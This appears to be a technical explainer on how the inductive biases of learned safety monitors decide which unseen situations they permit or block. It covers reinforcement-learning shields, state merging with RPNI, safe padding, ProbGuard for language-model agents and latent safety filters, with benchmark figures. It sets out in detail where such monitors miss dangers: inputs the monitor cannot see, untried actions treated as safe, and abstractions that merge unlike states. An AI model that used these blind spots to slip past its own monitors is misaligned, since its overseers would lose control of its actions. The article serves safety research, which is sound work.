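# How the inductive biases of learned safety models decide which unseen situations they block

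## What a safety monitor must assume about situations it has not seen

A safety monitor is a learned model that permits or blocks something before it takes effect, such as a robot's next movement, a command that a coding agent is about to run, or a message to or from a chatbot. To build one, engineers collect past cases, record which turned out safe and which did not, and fit a model that separates the two groups. They then use the model to permit or block each new case. Shields, safety filters, safety critics, guard models and permission checkers are all kinds of safety monitor, and the term used depends on the field.

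Most inputs a monitor receives after deployment differ in some way from all of its training examples. An input is an unseen situation if that difference could matter for safety. The training examples do not determine how the monitor should treat such an input, so its verdict depends on its inductive bias, the assumptions the learner uses to extend the examples to new inputs. If two monitors have the same training data but different inductive biases, one may block a robot movement that the other allows.

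### The monitor and its two errors

Much of the research comes out of reinforcement learning, where a program (the agent) learns by trial and error. At every step the agent is in some state, chooses an action and receives a reward. Its policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, and an episode is one run from start to finish, such as a single delivery flight by a drone. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of monitors that block actions at runtime, uses a delivery drone as its running example. Wind may push the drone into a building, so the shield computes the probability that each action leads to a collision within a fixed number of steps, and blocks any action whose probability exceeds a threshold. A high threshold gives a liberal shield and a low one a restrictive shield. Classical shields like this rely on a formal model of the environment that engineers supply,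 and their guarantees depend on how accurate that model is. A monitor that has to learn from examples which states are dangerous has no such model to rely on.

A moving robot still has to do something when the monitor blocks its planned action. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) therefore splits a safety filter into a monitor that checks the proposed action, a fallback policy that can keep the system safe, and an intervention scheme that replaces the proposed action with the fallback. The monitor often outputs a numerical safety margin, as in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026), and a threshold converts this margin into a decision to allow or block the action.

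A monitor's false-permit rate is the share of unsafe cases it lets through, and its false-block rate is the share of safe cases it blocks. Published figures often use a different denominator. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that 39.4% to 57.9% of the alarms from mainstream monitors of AI agents concerned safe behaviour. This share can be high even when the false-block rate is low. For example, a monitor that blocks 5% of 1,000 safe cases and 90% of 50 unsafe ones raises 95 alarms, of which 50, or 53%, are false.

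Some monitors also need a default rule for whether to permit or block an action when the model gives no verdict. For instance, the drone's shield has no safe action available once the drone enters a state where every action is too risky. The overview article suggests handling such states with a predefined action, like braking or landing, or with the least dangerous action available.

### Why the examples cannot settle a new case

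Suppose a robot drives toward a wall and brakes at a marked line, and the monitor's only input is the speed of approach. At speeds 1, 2 and 3 the robot stopped with clearances of 2.4, 2.2 and 2.0. At speeds 8 and 9 it crashed. Every speed above 5 ends in a crash, but nobody could know that from these five examples alone.

The five examples do not determine whether the monitor should permit a speed of 4.5. The rules "safe up to 5" and "safe up to 4" both fit all five, but the first permits 4.5 and the second blocks it. The same problem arises at any untested speed. If a rule fits the data, changing its output at that one speed produces another rule that also fits, because no example lies there. More data does not help, since even a thousand tested speeds would leave untested ones between them.

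Some of these rules are silly, such as the rule that every speed up to 5 is safe except exactly 4.5. We dismiss that rule because of our beliefs about brakes and momentum, which the five examples do not contain. Such beliefs count as bias under Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition, which Gordon and desJardins quote in their survey of the subject: any basis for preferring one generalization to another "other than strict consistency with the instances."

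The general form of this argument is called the no-free-lunch theorems. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate it with bowls of oatmeal that have three yes-or-no features (hot, bright, reeking), which makes eight kinds of bowl. If a learner has tasted six of them, the other two can be tasty or not in four combinations. Whatever the learner predicts, it is entirely right under one combination, half right under two and entirely wrong under one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject the conclusion, drawn by some computer scientists, that all learning algorithms are equally good on average. That average gives all four combinations equal weight, which amounts to assuming a world in which past cases carry no information about new ones. They accept the weaker claim that no algorithm working from data alone does well in every situation where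 some other algorithm would. Every safety monitor therefore has some bias, and its designers can only ask whether that bias suits the hazard.

A good test score is weak evidence of how a safety monitor will treat situations unlike those in its training data. Developers usually test a model on data held back from training, which comes from the same source as the training data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) showed that one training procedure can return many models that score equally well on such held-out data but behave very differently in deployment. Its examples came from computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and clinical risk prediction.

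In most of machine learning, a learner can try a new case and see what happens. The robot could find out whether 5.3 is safe by driving at 5.3, but if it isn't, the robot may not get another try. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that nearly all learning theory assumes that no single mistake does too much harm. Without that assumption, and without help, "any untried action could lead to paradise or disaster". They let the learner consult a mentor, which adds asking to permitting and blocking as a possible default. In a follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), the learner mostly follows an ordinary algorithm and asks only in unfamiliar situations.

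A learner with a mentor still needs a bias, because something has to determine which situations count as unfamiliar. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that an action the mentor approved in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. They prove that even with this assumption, in the worst case, a learner either keeps asking for help forever or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The requests and the extra risk both shrink toward zero only under a further assumption, for example that the mentor's policy belongs to a sufficiently simple class.

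### Between the examples, beyond them, and out of the monitor's view

Speeds 4.5 and 5.3 lie between tested speeds. If we assume that danger only rises with speed, the examples on either side leave one unknown, the speed between 3 and 8 at which the outcome changes from stopping to crashing. The monitor's inductive bias determines where in that range it places the threshold.

Speed 14 is far above the tested speeds, so a monitor has only examples at lower speeds to judge it by. If the monitor assumes that danger rises with speed, it can decide the case immediately. Without such an assumption, it may have no basis for a decision. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a system that learned to find abnormal lung scans from images taken before 2019 and might miss abnormalities due to COVID-19, since its training data contained none. Speed 0 is also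 outside the tested range, though only just, and some monitors have trouble with it even though it is easy to judge by common sense.

If the robot approaches at speed 3 on a wet floor, the monitor's input is identical to one of its safe examples, so the monitor cannot recognise the case as new. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) demonstrates this failure with a robot arm that held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. A monitor using only colour images failed to prevent overheating in 17 of 20 trials, while one that also received infrared images, both in training and in use, never failed. In a second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle of rice. The camera could show a spill, but it could not show beforehand whether the bottle was full. For more than half of the movements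 that caused a spill, the camera-only model had estimated the probability of one at below 0.2.

Better training on the same inputs cannot always fix this. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) constructs a system with two quantities, only one of which the monitor receives. The visible quantity stays at zero. The hidden one either stays at zero, and the system remains safe forever, or starts slightly above zero and grows exponentially, and the system becomes arbitrarily unsafe. The monitor's input is the same in both runs at every moment, so no monitor with this input can tell them apart.

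The proof depends on a hidden quantity that cannot be detected from the input, grows, and does damage without limit. If the damage is limited, a safety margin can account for it. For example, if a wet floor never reduces the robot's clearance by more than 1.0, the monitor can require 1.0 more clearance than it otherwise would, although it will then block some speeds that are safe on a dry floor. But someone has to know that limit, because a monitor whose only input is speed cannot determine it.

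### The same five examples under different biases

Several simple monitors can learn from the robot's five runs without contradicting any of them.

One monitor divides the speeds into cells of width 5, starting at 0, and gives each cell the verdict of the examples inside it. This is a small example of state merging, which treats several situations as one and gives them the same verdict. The cell from 0 to 5 contains three safe stops, so the monitor permits 0 and 4.5. The cell from 5 to 10 contains two crashes, so it blocks 5.3. Speed 14 falls into an empty cell, so the default rule applies. If all the edges move down by one, 4.5 shares a cell with the crash at 8, and the monitor wrongly blocks it even though the data have not changed.

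Another monitor assumes a limit on how much clearance the robot can lose per unit of speed. The assumption of Plaut and colleagues has the same shape: the loss from acting on what one learned in a different situation is at most a constant, *L*, times the distance between the two situations. For the robot, a clearance of 2.0 at speed 3 means that the clearance at a higher speed *v* is at least

2.0 − *L* × (*v* − 3),

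and the monitor permits *v* as long as this worst case stays above zero. With *L* = 0.8 it permits speeds up to 5.5, which makes 5.3 a false permit. With *L* = 1.5 it permits only up to 4.33, which makes 4.5 a false block. Below speed 1 the same reasoning runs in the other direction from the clearance of 2.4, and 0 passes under both limits.

The examples only weakly constrain *L*. Between speeds 3 and 8 the clearance fell from 2.0 to zero, an average loss of at least 0.4 per unit of speed, so the data rule out smaller limits but fit every larger one. The true average loss between 3 and 5 is 1.0, and a monitor with that limit would permit speeds up to 5 and block the rest, but the five runs give no reason to choose 1.0 over other values that fit. The three safe stops alone would suggest a limit that is too low, since they show a loss of only 0.2 per unit.

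A linear classifier uses only the labels, not the clearances. With speed as the only input, it is a single cut-off speed, commonly set as far as possible from the nearest example on either side. That puts the boundary at 5.5, halfway between 3 and 8, so the monitor allows 5.3. The boundary depends heavily on which speeds were tested. If the slowest crash in the data had been at 7, the boundary would have been at 5, which is correct.

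The last monitor detects unfamiliar inputs. It permits only speeds within 0.75 of a safe example, which means speeds from 0.25 to 3.75. It correctly blocks 5.3 and 14, but it also blocks 4.5 and 0, the speed of a robot standing still. Some monitors build in a similar distance by using a kernel, a function that scores how alike two inputs are.

| Monitor | Speed 0 (safe) | Speed 4.5 (safe) | Speed 5.3 (crash) | Speed 14 (crash) |
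|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells of width 5 from 0 | permit | permit | block | default rule |
| Same cells, edges moved down by 1 | permit | false block | block | default rule |
| Clearance falls by at most 0.8 per unit | permit | permit | false permit | block |
| Clearance falls by at most 1.5 per unit | permit | false block | block | block |
| Linear classifier, boundary at 5.5 | permit | permit | false permit | block |
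| Within 0.75 of a safe example | false block | false block | block | block |

With blocking as the default, the cells that start at 0 classify all four speeds correctly, but only because one of their edges happens to fall on 5. The detector makes no false permits here, but its bias does not rule them out. If the robot's wheels slipped at speeds near 1.5, the detector would still permit 1.5 because that speed is close to two safe examples.

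### Permitting only what every fitting rule permits

Since many rules fit the examples, a cautious designer might refuse to choose among them. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) make this idea precise in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, which studies classifiers that may abstain. From a class of candidate rules, they keep every rule that classifies all the examples correctly, and give a verdict only where all the remaining rules agree. Under the corresponding unanimity rule, a safety monitor permits a case if every remaining rule labels it safe, and blocks it otherwise.

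Suppose the class consists of all rules of the form "safe up to some speed". The rules that fit the robot's runs have cut-offs between 3 and 8. They all label a speed of 0 safe, so the monitor permits it. The monitor blocks 4.5 and 5.3 because the rules differ on them, and 14 because every rule labels it unsafe. It makes one false block, at 4.5, and no false permits.

The monitor never permits an unsafe case because the true rule, "safe up to 5", is in the class and fits the examples, which are all correct. The monitor permits a case only when every rule that fits the examples labels it safe, so the true rule must label it safe too. This holds for any input, near the examples or far from them. El-Yaniv and Wiener also prove that no method with the same certainty can give verdicts on more cases. If another method permits a case on which two fitting rules disagree, it cannot guarantee that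 the case is safe, because the rule that labels it unsafe also fits the examples and could be the true one.

For linear classifiers, a computer can check a new case without listing all the rules. It adds the case to the examples with the label "safe" and checks whether some rule fits them all, then repeats the check with the label "unsafe". If some rule fits each time, the monitor blocks the case. A crash at 4.5 would fit a cut-off of 4, and a safe stop at 4.5 would fit a cut-off of 5, so 4.5 stays blocked. No cut-off produces a crash at 0 and a safe stop at 1, so the monitor allows 0.

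The argument holds only if the class contains the truth and the labels are free of noise. If slipping wheels made speeds near 1.5 unsafe, no single cut-off would describe which speeds are safe, so the truth would lie outside the class. The monitor would still permit 1.5, because every fitting cut-off would allow it. If someone had logged a crash at speed 6 as a safe stop, every fitting cut-off would lie at 6 or higher, and the monitor would permit 5.3. The argument also fails on the wet floor, where speed alone no longer determines the outcome.

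A wider class of rules is more likely to contain the true one, but it also makes unanimity rarer. If the class includes rules of the form "safe between a lowest and a highest speed", the monitor blocks 0, because the lowest safe speed could be anything up to 1. If the class includes every conceivable rule, only speeds 1, 2 and 3 pass, because a fitting rule that labels any other speed safe can have that one verdict reversed and still fit. Goldwasser and colleagues note that rejecting every input guarantees zero errors, and the unanimity rule can come close to rejecting every input.

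How close depends on the class. For a finite class of |*F*| rules and *m* examples, El-Yaniv and Wiener show that with probability 1 − δ the fitting rules agree on a share of cases of at least

1 − (|*F*| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / *m*,

provided that new cases come from the same source as the examples. With 20 rules, 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, that is 98%. With 2,000 rules the formula guarantees nothing. For infinite classes the share can be zero however many examples there are. Their construction places the data on two arcs that bulge toward each other, with a straight line between them as the true boundary. The lines that fit the examples agree only inside polygons whose corners lie on the arcs, and such a polygon touches its arc at the corners and nowhere else, so a new point on the arc practically never falls inside. Data of a more ordinary shape, such as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters,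 do allow a useful guarantee for linear classifiers.

*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) later described the star number, the property of a class that matters when nothing is known about where the cases come from. It is the largest number of cases for which the class contains one base rule and, for each case, another rule that differs from the base rule on that case alone. If the star number is finite, abstentions become rare as cases accumulate, but there is no such guarantee if it is infinite. The star number is infinite for a class that contains "everything is safe" and also, for every possible situation, "everything is safe except this". Large neural networks can fit almost any labelling of their training data, so a literal unanimity rule over everything such a network could represent would block nearly every new situation.

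One way to soften the rule is to ignore theories that the data make implausible. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) take this approach in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* They consider a set of theories of the world, one of which is correct, and use the highest estimate of harm from any theory that remains plausible given the evidence. A setting between 0 and 1 determines how plausible a theory must be to count. The guarantee still requires the correct theory to have had some prior probability, which is the probabilistic form of the earlier condition that the class contain the correct theory.

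One test of the method used a simulated gambling machine with ten arms that explodes when a reward exceeds a certain level, over 10,000 episodes of at most 25 steps each. With the setting near 0, almost every theory counted, and the monitor rejected nearly all actions, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With the setting near 1, only the most probable theory counted, so the monitor seldom intervened and the agent died often. Settings in the middle performed about as well as a simpler monitor that averages the theories' predictions, weighted by plausibility. Some had more deaths and less reward than the simpler monitor, while others had fewer deaths and more reward.

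## A reinforcement learning shield that merges similar states

*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) uses an algorithm to choose which states to merge while the agent is still learning. By contrast, the designers of the monitor that sorts approach speeds into cells of width 5 fixed their merging rule before they had any data. The shield starts with no knowledge of the environment. It records each training episode, builds a model from the record, and blocks actions that lead to failure in the model. Because the model treats some situations as the same, the shield can block an action that the agent has never tried in its current situation.

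### The shield as a game against the environment

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced shields to reinforcement learning in two forms. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions at every step. A post-posed shield replaces the agent's chosen action if it is unsafe. Both are designed for minimum interference, which means they forbid an action only if it could endanger safety. Waga and colleagues use the preemptive form.

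The shield solves a game to find out which actions could endanger safety. In each round, the agent picks an action and the environment picks a response. The agent loses if an unsafe event ever happens. The shield permits an action only if the agent can stay safe forever afterwards, however the environment responds.

One of the benchmarks, a 100-litre water tank that must never run full or empty, shows why this requires planning ahead. While the valve is open, 1 or 2 litres flow in at each step, and 0 or 1 litre flows out. Once the valve is opened or closed, it must stay that way for three steps. Opening it can therefore add up to 6 litres before the agent can close it again, so the shield must block opening the valve when the tank holds 94 litres or more.

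Alshiekh and colleagues let the engineers' model be coarse, as long as it allows for everything the real environment can do. Waga and colleagues instead learn their model from the agent's episodes.

### How RPNI merges the nodes of a prefix tree

Suppose a robot walks along a ledge of four tiles, numbered from west to east, and can only step east or south. There is a cliff south of tiles 2 and 3, and solid ground south of tiles 1 and 4. The shield receives the robot's actions and whether each step ended safely or in a fall, but not the tile number. (The shield in the CliffWalk benchmark of Waga and colleagues receives similarly little information.) Every episode starts on tile 1. In the first episode, the robot steps east, then south, and falls. In the second, it steps east three times and the episode ends.

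The learning algorithm first arranges these episodes in a prefix tree, which has one node for every sequence of actions that has occurred. Episodes that begin the same way share their first nodes. The tile numbers here are only for the reader:

```
tile 1 --east: safe--> tile 2 --east: safe--> tile 3 --east: safe--> tile 4
                         |
                         +--south: fall--> end
```

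The tree contains one dangerous action, stepping south from tile 2, and no information about stepping south anywhere else. To generalise, Waga and colleagues use a variant of RPNI (regular positive and negative inference), an algorithm that turns such trees into compact state machines. RPNI works outward from the root and merges each node with an earlier one unless a merged node would then have two different outcomes for the same action. Each action may lead to only one state, so if two merged nodes both have a step east, the nodes those steps lead to must merge too.

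On the ledge, RPNI first tries to merge tile 2 with tile 1. Both have a safe step east, and only tile 2 has a record of a step south, so the data don't contradict the merge. Tiles 3 and 4 then have to join too, and the whole ledge becomes a single state in which east is safe and south is a fall. The merged state prevents a fall from tile 3 that the robot has never experienced, but it also blocks a safe step south from tile 4. If the goal lies south of tile 4, the robot can no longer reach it.

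One safe step south from tile 4 would reveal the mistake. With that episode in the tree, merging tiles 1 and 2 would produce a state where stepping south is both safe and a fall, so RPNI rejects the merge. The same conflict also prevents RPNI from merging tiles 2 and 3, because that merge would again include tile 4. The shield therefore loses its correct block on tile 3 along with its false block on tile 4.

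### A minimum depth for merges and a safe sink for untried actions

Early in training there is little data to contradict any merge, so plain RPNI merges too much, and the resulting shield can block exploration that the agent needs. Waga and colleagues therefore allow two nodes to merge only if the same sequence of actions and outcomes has followed both, and only if that sequence is longer than a minimum depth. With a minimum depth of 2, nothing on the four-tile ledge merges, because even tiles 1 and 2 share only two steps east.

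The minimum depth changes during training. Apart from rounding, it is

(maximum episode length − mean episode length so far) / mean episode length so far,

with a cap of 5. If episodes may last 100 steps and have averaged 20, the minimum is 4. At an average of 50 it is 1. Merging thus becomes easier as episodes get longer, which is what usually happens when an agent learns to avoid early failures. But episodes also stay short when an agent reaches its goal quickly, and the formula treats both cases alike. Waga and colleagues leave a closer study of the threshold to future work.

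Two states can also share a long continuation without being alike. If the ledge had ten tiles and the robot had once walked its full length, tiles 1 and 2 would share eight safe steps east. That exceeds any minimum the formula can produce, so the shield would again merge the whole ledge.

When fewer states are merged, more actions have no recorded outcome. The original construction blocks these actions because the model contains no path on which they stay safe. On the unmerged ledge, no action on tile 4 has a recorded outcome, so the shield would block them all. Because it plans ahead, it would then block the step onto tile 4, then the step onto tile 3, and finally every action on tile 1. Waga and colleagues instead let every untried action lead to an extra state that counts as safe, called the safe sink. An action that has caused a violation under one response of the environment stays blocked,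 even if its outcomes under other responses are unknown.

| Shield for the four-tile ledge | South from 1 (safe) | South from 2 (known fall) | South from 3 (untried fall) | South from 4 (safe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RPNI | false block | block | block | false block |
| Minimum depth 2, untried actions blocked | false block | block | block | false block |
| Minimum depth 2, untried actions permitted | permit | block | false permit | permit |

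Both changes shift errors from false blocks to false permits. The safe sink does this by permitting any action with no recorded outcome. The minimum depth does it by preventing merges. Because the sink treats untried actions as safe, a merge can only replace that assumption with a recorded outcome, so it can add blocks but never remove them. Preventing a merge therefore leaves the shield at least as permissive as it would have been with the merge.

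### What the safety theorem requires

Waga and colleagues prove that an agent using the shield never violates the safety specification, whatever the environment does, provided that the learned model abstracts the real system. A model abstracts the system if every sequence of actions and responses possible in the system is also possible in the model and has the same outcome there. The condition also assumes that the agent's action and the environment's response together determine the outcome.

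RPNI provably learns a correct model when its data include a finite set of sequences called the characteristic set. The shield can keep some of these sequences out of the data. If it blocks the step south from tile 4, the robot never produces the episode RPNI needs to distinguish tile 4 from tile 2, however long it trains. Waga and colleagues acknowledge that the data may lack the characteristic set even in the limit.

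They argue that the shield still becomes safe in the limit. If the agent eventually tries every permitted action, and episodes are long enough to reach every state, the data will cover the part of the system that the shield leaves open. The data will then reveal any unsafe action there, and the shield will block it. The argument does not bound the number of failures along the way or imply that the shield will ever release a safe action it has wrongly blocked. On the ledge, the false permit on tile 3 disappears after one fall, while the false block on tile 4 can last forever. This is a good reason to lean toward permitting in a simulator, where a fall only requires a restart, but on a physical robot each such correction may require a crash.

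*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in a shield that is given the possible transitions but has to estimate their probabilities. Suppose the data put an action's risk between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the lower one and permits it. The robust shield blocks actions with too little data just as it blocks those known to be risky, so it can close off large safe regions from the start. To counter this, Brorholt and colleagues let the agent pick a random action at 5% of steps, including actions that the shield blocks. In two of their five environments, an agent that explored only permitted actions missed better routes.

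### Seven benchmarks

Waga and colleagues compared their dynamic shield with safe padding (an older method for unknown environments) and with learning without a shield on seven benchmarks. They trained 30 controllers with each method on each benchmark, 630 in all, for between 100,000 and 500,000 steps each. They counted the training episodes that contained undesired behaviour, then ran the best controller from each training run for 30 more episodes. A controller's safe rate is the share of those 30 episodes without undesired behaviour.

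| Benchmark | Undesired episodes, no shield | Undesired episodes, safe padding | Undesired episodes, dynamic shield | Final safe rate, no shield | Final safe rate, dynamic shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaterTank | 1,884 | 1,892 | 177 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GridWorld | 6,996 | 7,322 | 5,623 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| CliffWalk | 1,493 | 1,529 | 478 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Taxi | 8,723 | 2,057 | 38 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
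| SelfDrivingCar | 6,403 | 6,455 | 5,662 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SideWalk | 374 | 428 | 273 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| CarRacing | 180 | 141 | 42 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The dynamic shield had the lowest average number of undesired episodes on every benchmark. It cut them by more than 99% in Taxi and 77% in CarRacing, but by only 12% in SelfDrivingCar. In SideWalk, where a simulated robot has to stay off the road, they fell from 374 to 273, but the runs differed so much that the drop could be chance.

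In GridWorld, two robots share a five-by-five grid, and one of them has to reach a goal without touching the walls or the other robot. The shield made training safer there, but the final controllers were worse. Their safe rate fell from 0.80 to 0.73 and their mean reward from 0.37 to 0.07. In SideWalk, the mean reward fell from 0.93 to 0.67. Waga and colleagues think the shield probably also blocked useful exploration when it generalised from failures. The GridWorld shield seems especially prone to this because its input includes only whether the robot has just hit a wall or the other robot, so it cannot tell two positions apart until the same action has different results in them.

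The benchmarks favoured the method in some respects. Waga and colleagues removed any randomness that the shield could not observe, and CarRacing used one fixed track throughout. They also simplified the shield's input by hand. In SelfDrivingCar, for example, the shield received only the 60-by-60-pixel cell containing the car, not its exact position. The results therefore show how well the shield generalises from its experience within a familiar environment, but not how it would handle a new track.

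### Why safe padding left the agent unprotected

Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2020), in *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints*, designed safe padding to keep an agent some distance from danger. The agent counts where each action has taken it and turns the counts into transition probabilities *P*. It then looks up to *H* steps ahead. A state *x* gets the value *u*(*x*, *H*) = 1 at the end of this horizon if it is safe and 0 if it is not, and for earlier steps

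*u*(*x*, *k*) = the minimum over actions *a* of Σ *P*(*x*, *a*, *x′*) × *u*(*x′*, *k* + 1),

where the sum runs over the possible next states *x′*. The risk of taking action *a* in state *s* is 1 − Σ *P*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) × *u*(*s′*, 0), and safe padding permits the action only if this is below a critical level.

Taking the minimum amounts to assuming that the agent will choose the worst available action at every later step. A shield requires only that some later choice be safe. Suppose the robot on the ledge has already fallen from tiles 2 and 3 and is back on tile 2. Stepping south has a risk of 1. Stepping east also has a risk of 1, because the worst action on tile 3 is another fall. Safe padding blocks both steps, whereas a shield would permit the step east.

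In the experiments of Waga and colleagues, an agent with no permitted action explored as if it had no monitor. On tile 2, it would be free to step off the same cliff again. They report that safe padding often found no safe action, because a single harmful action makes a state count as unsafe. The default rule then permitted every action where the estimated danger was highest. Safe padding also does not merge states, so a failure in one state rarely protects the agent in another. On five of the seven benchmarks, agents with safe padding had more undesired episodes than agents with no shield, though the differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

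Safe padding did better in its original tests. In a slippery grid it cut the share of training episodes that ended in failure from 36.48% to 0%, and in the game Pacman from 52.69% to 10.77%. In those tests, however, the agent started with approximate knowledge of how its actions moved it and could observe which nearby states were unsafe, whereas Waga and colleagues tested the method without prior knowledge of the system.

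The shield of Brorholt and colleagues uses a different default, which keeps some protection when no action meets the limit. It permits only the safest action and any others whose estimated chance of staying safe is within one percentage point of the safest action's. Their robust shields relied mostly on this fallback until the first update after 1,000 episodes, because every action looked too dangerous at first.

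Even so, the robust shield did not always make behaviour safer. In a simulation where an aircraft must avoid another plane, the agent found an imperfect route early and flew it often. As data accumulated, that route looked safer than alternatives the agent had barely explored. The shield then kept the agent on it, even though a safer route may have existed.

### Merging states when outcomes are random

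A robot on a slippery floor may step east twice from the same tile and end up in different places. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (Tappler, Pranger and colleagues, 2022) handles this by storing in the prefix tree how often each outcome occurred. The learning algorithm, IOALERGIA, merges two nodes if a statistical test finds no significant difference between what followed them. Lack of data favours merging here too, because the test rarely finds a significant difference between nodes with only a few visits each.

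Tappler and colleagues use two defaults for untried actions. During training, an untried action is modeled as leaving the agent in its current state, so it counts as no more dangerous than staying there. For the shield that remains in place after training, they propose modeling untried actions as leading to a state that violates the specification, which blocks them. Untried actions were permitted to allow exploration, which no longer matters after training. Their experiments do not compare the two defaults.

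The experiments used 24 slippery grids with pits, made from three layouts in eight sizes each. In the larger grids of two layouts, agents with a shield learned faster and fell into pits less often. In one medium-sized grid, agents with a shield began to reach the goal after about 7,000 episodes, while those without one needed about twice as many. In the third layout, where the pits lay farther from the best paths, the shield made almost no difference.

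Merging seems to help when the learned model is smaller than the environment. In one of the layouts, the models for the three smallest grids had slightly more states than the grids had tiles, and the shield barely helped. In the larger grids, the models had fewer states than there were tiles, and the benefit grew with the difference. A shield that has merged many tiles into one state can apply what the agent learned on one of them to all the others.

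Randomness also makes it harder to conclude that an outcome is impossible. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes a known minimum probability for every possible transition when the learner does not know in advance which transitions can occur. If that minimum is 1%, 300 tries would miss a possible fall only about 5% of the time. Without such an assumption, no number of safe tries could rule out a rarer fall.

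### ProbGuard and transitions that never occurred

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) applies learned models of this kind to agents that run on language models. Domain experts choose a set of yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen and whether it has been away too long. All situations with the same answers become one state. ProbGuard would therefore treat a pot of water and a pan of hot oil the same way unless the experts added a condition to separate them. It has no check like RPNI's, which rejects a merge when the data contradict it.

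From recorded runs, ProbGuard learns a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. It then computes the chance that the agent will stay safe from its current state onward, and intervenes if this falls below a threshold. Raw frequencies would give a transition that never occurred a probability of zero. ProbGuard instead adds one imaginary observation to every transition that the experts consider possible. If the agent left state *i* a total of *n* times, *m* of them to state *j*, and *k* next states are possible, the estimated probability of moving from *i* to *j* is

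(*m* + 1) / (*n* + *k*).

Suppose one of a state's three possible next states is unsafe, and the agent has left the state 30 times without entering the unsafe one. The formula gives that transition a probability of 1/33, or about 3%. At that rate, an agent that passes through the state 20 times has an estimated 46% chance of entering the unsafe state. After 300 safe departures, the estimate for a single pass drops to 0.3%. Smoothing gives an unseen danger a nonzero probability that shrinks as safe experience accumulates, whereas the safe sink permits an unknown action until it fails.

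Wang and colleagues dropped the smoothing for autonomous driving. At each step, a car stays in the same abstract state with a probability above 99.9%, and with smoothing their statistical guarantee would have required an impractical amount of data. The driving monitor uses raw frequencies, so a route to a collision that never appeared in the recorded runs counts as impossible.

Both monitors learned from only 30 runs per scenario or task. The guarantee would have required at least 185 runs for driving and 530 for the household tasks, and up to about 100,000 for some household tasks. It also covers only errors in estimating the probabilities, so more runs do not fix the errors that arise when one abstract state combines situations with different risks.

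In the driving tests, ProbGuard warned before every violation in seven simulated scenarios. At a threshold of 0.3 it raised no false alarms on safe runs, but one warning came 0.01 seconds before the violation and another 0.34 seconds before a collision, too late to be much use. At 0.7 these two warnings came 15 and 24 seconds ahead, but the monitor also flagged every safe run. At 0.5 it flagged 75% of safe runs.

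The household tests used an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Without a monitor, 40.63% of runs were unsafe and 59.38% completed their task. When ProbGuard halted the agent at a threshold of 0.9, 2.60% of runs were unsafe and 10.42% completed the task. Compared with the unmonitored agent, this left about 6% of the unsafe behaviour but lost about 82% of the completed tasks. A threshold of 0.3 lost only 18% of the completed tasks but left 72% of the unsafe behaviour.

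Wang and colleagues also tried a milder intervention at the threshold of 0.9. ProbGuard added a description of the predicted danger to the agent's prompt and let the agent continue instead of halting it. Unsafe runs fell to 14.07%, and 47.74% of runs completed their task. The completion rate was about the same as with halting at 0.3, but less than half as many runs were unsafe, because an agent that receives a false alarm can still finish its task.

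## A robot safety filter that reads a compressed representation

A robot that works from camera images almost never receives the same input twice, so its safety monitor has to treat some images as alike. A shield that merges states does this with an explicit rule, but in robotics a neural network more often does it by compressing each image into a short list of numbers, called a latent. If the latent leaves out an obstacle, the monitor has to evaluate the robot's next move without information about where the obstacle is. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measured how many safe actions a monitor blocks because of what its latent leaves out.

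### World models and latents

A world model is a learned model that predicts the consequences of an agent's actions. Ha and Schmidhuber built one for a car-racing video game in *World Models* (2018). One neural network, the encoder, compressed each 64-by-64-pixel colour image from 12,288 numbers to 32, called a latent. Another network predicted the next latent from the current latent and an action. With such a model, a robot can compare actions by their predicted results before it takes any.

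Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a safety monitor on top of a world model and called it a latent safety filter. From images labelled safe or unsafe, a classifier learns to give each latent *z* a margin *ℓ*(*z*), which is negative for failures. But a failure can become unavoidable before it is visible. If a robot arm yanks the bottom of an open bag of sweets too hard, the sweets will spill whatever the arm does next. The filter therefore also learns a value that looks ahead:

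*V*(*z*) = the smaller of *ℓ*(*z*) and the maximum over actions *a* of *V*(*z′*),

where *z′* is the latent that the world model predicts after action *a*. The value is negative if even the best sequence of actions leads to a failure. While the value is positive, the robot acts freely. Otherwise the filter takes over with the action that has the highest value. Nakamura and colleagues point out that even an exact solution would only assure that the robot does its best to avoid failure "in its representation of the world".

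### Two scenes with the same latent get the same verdict

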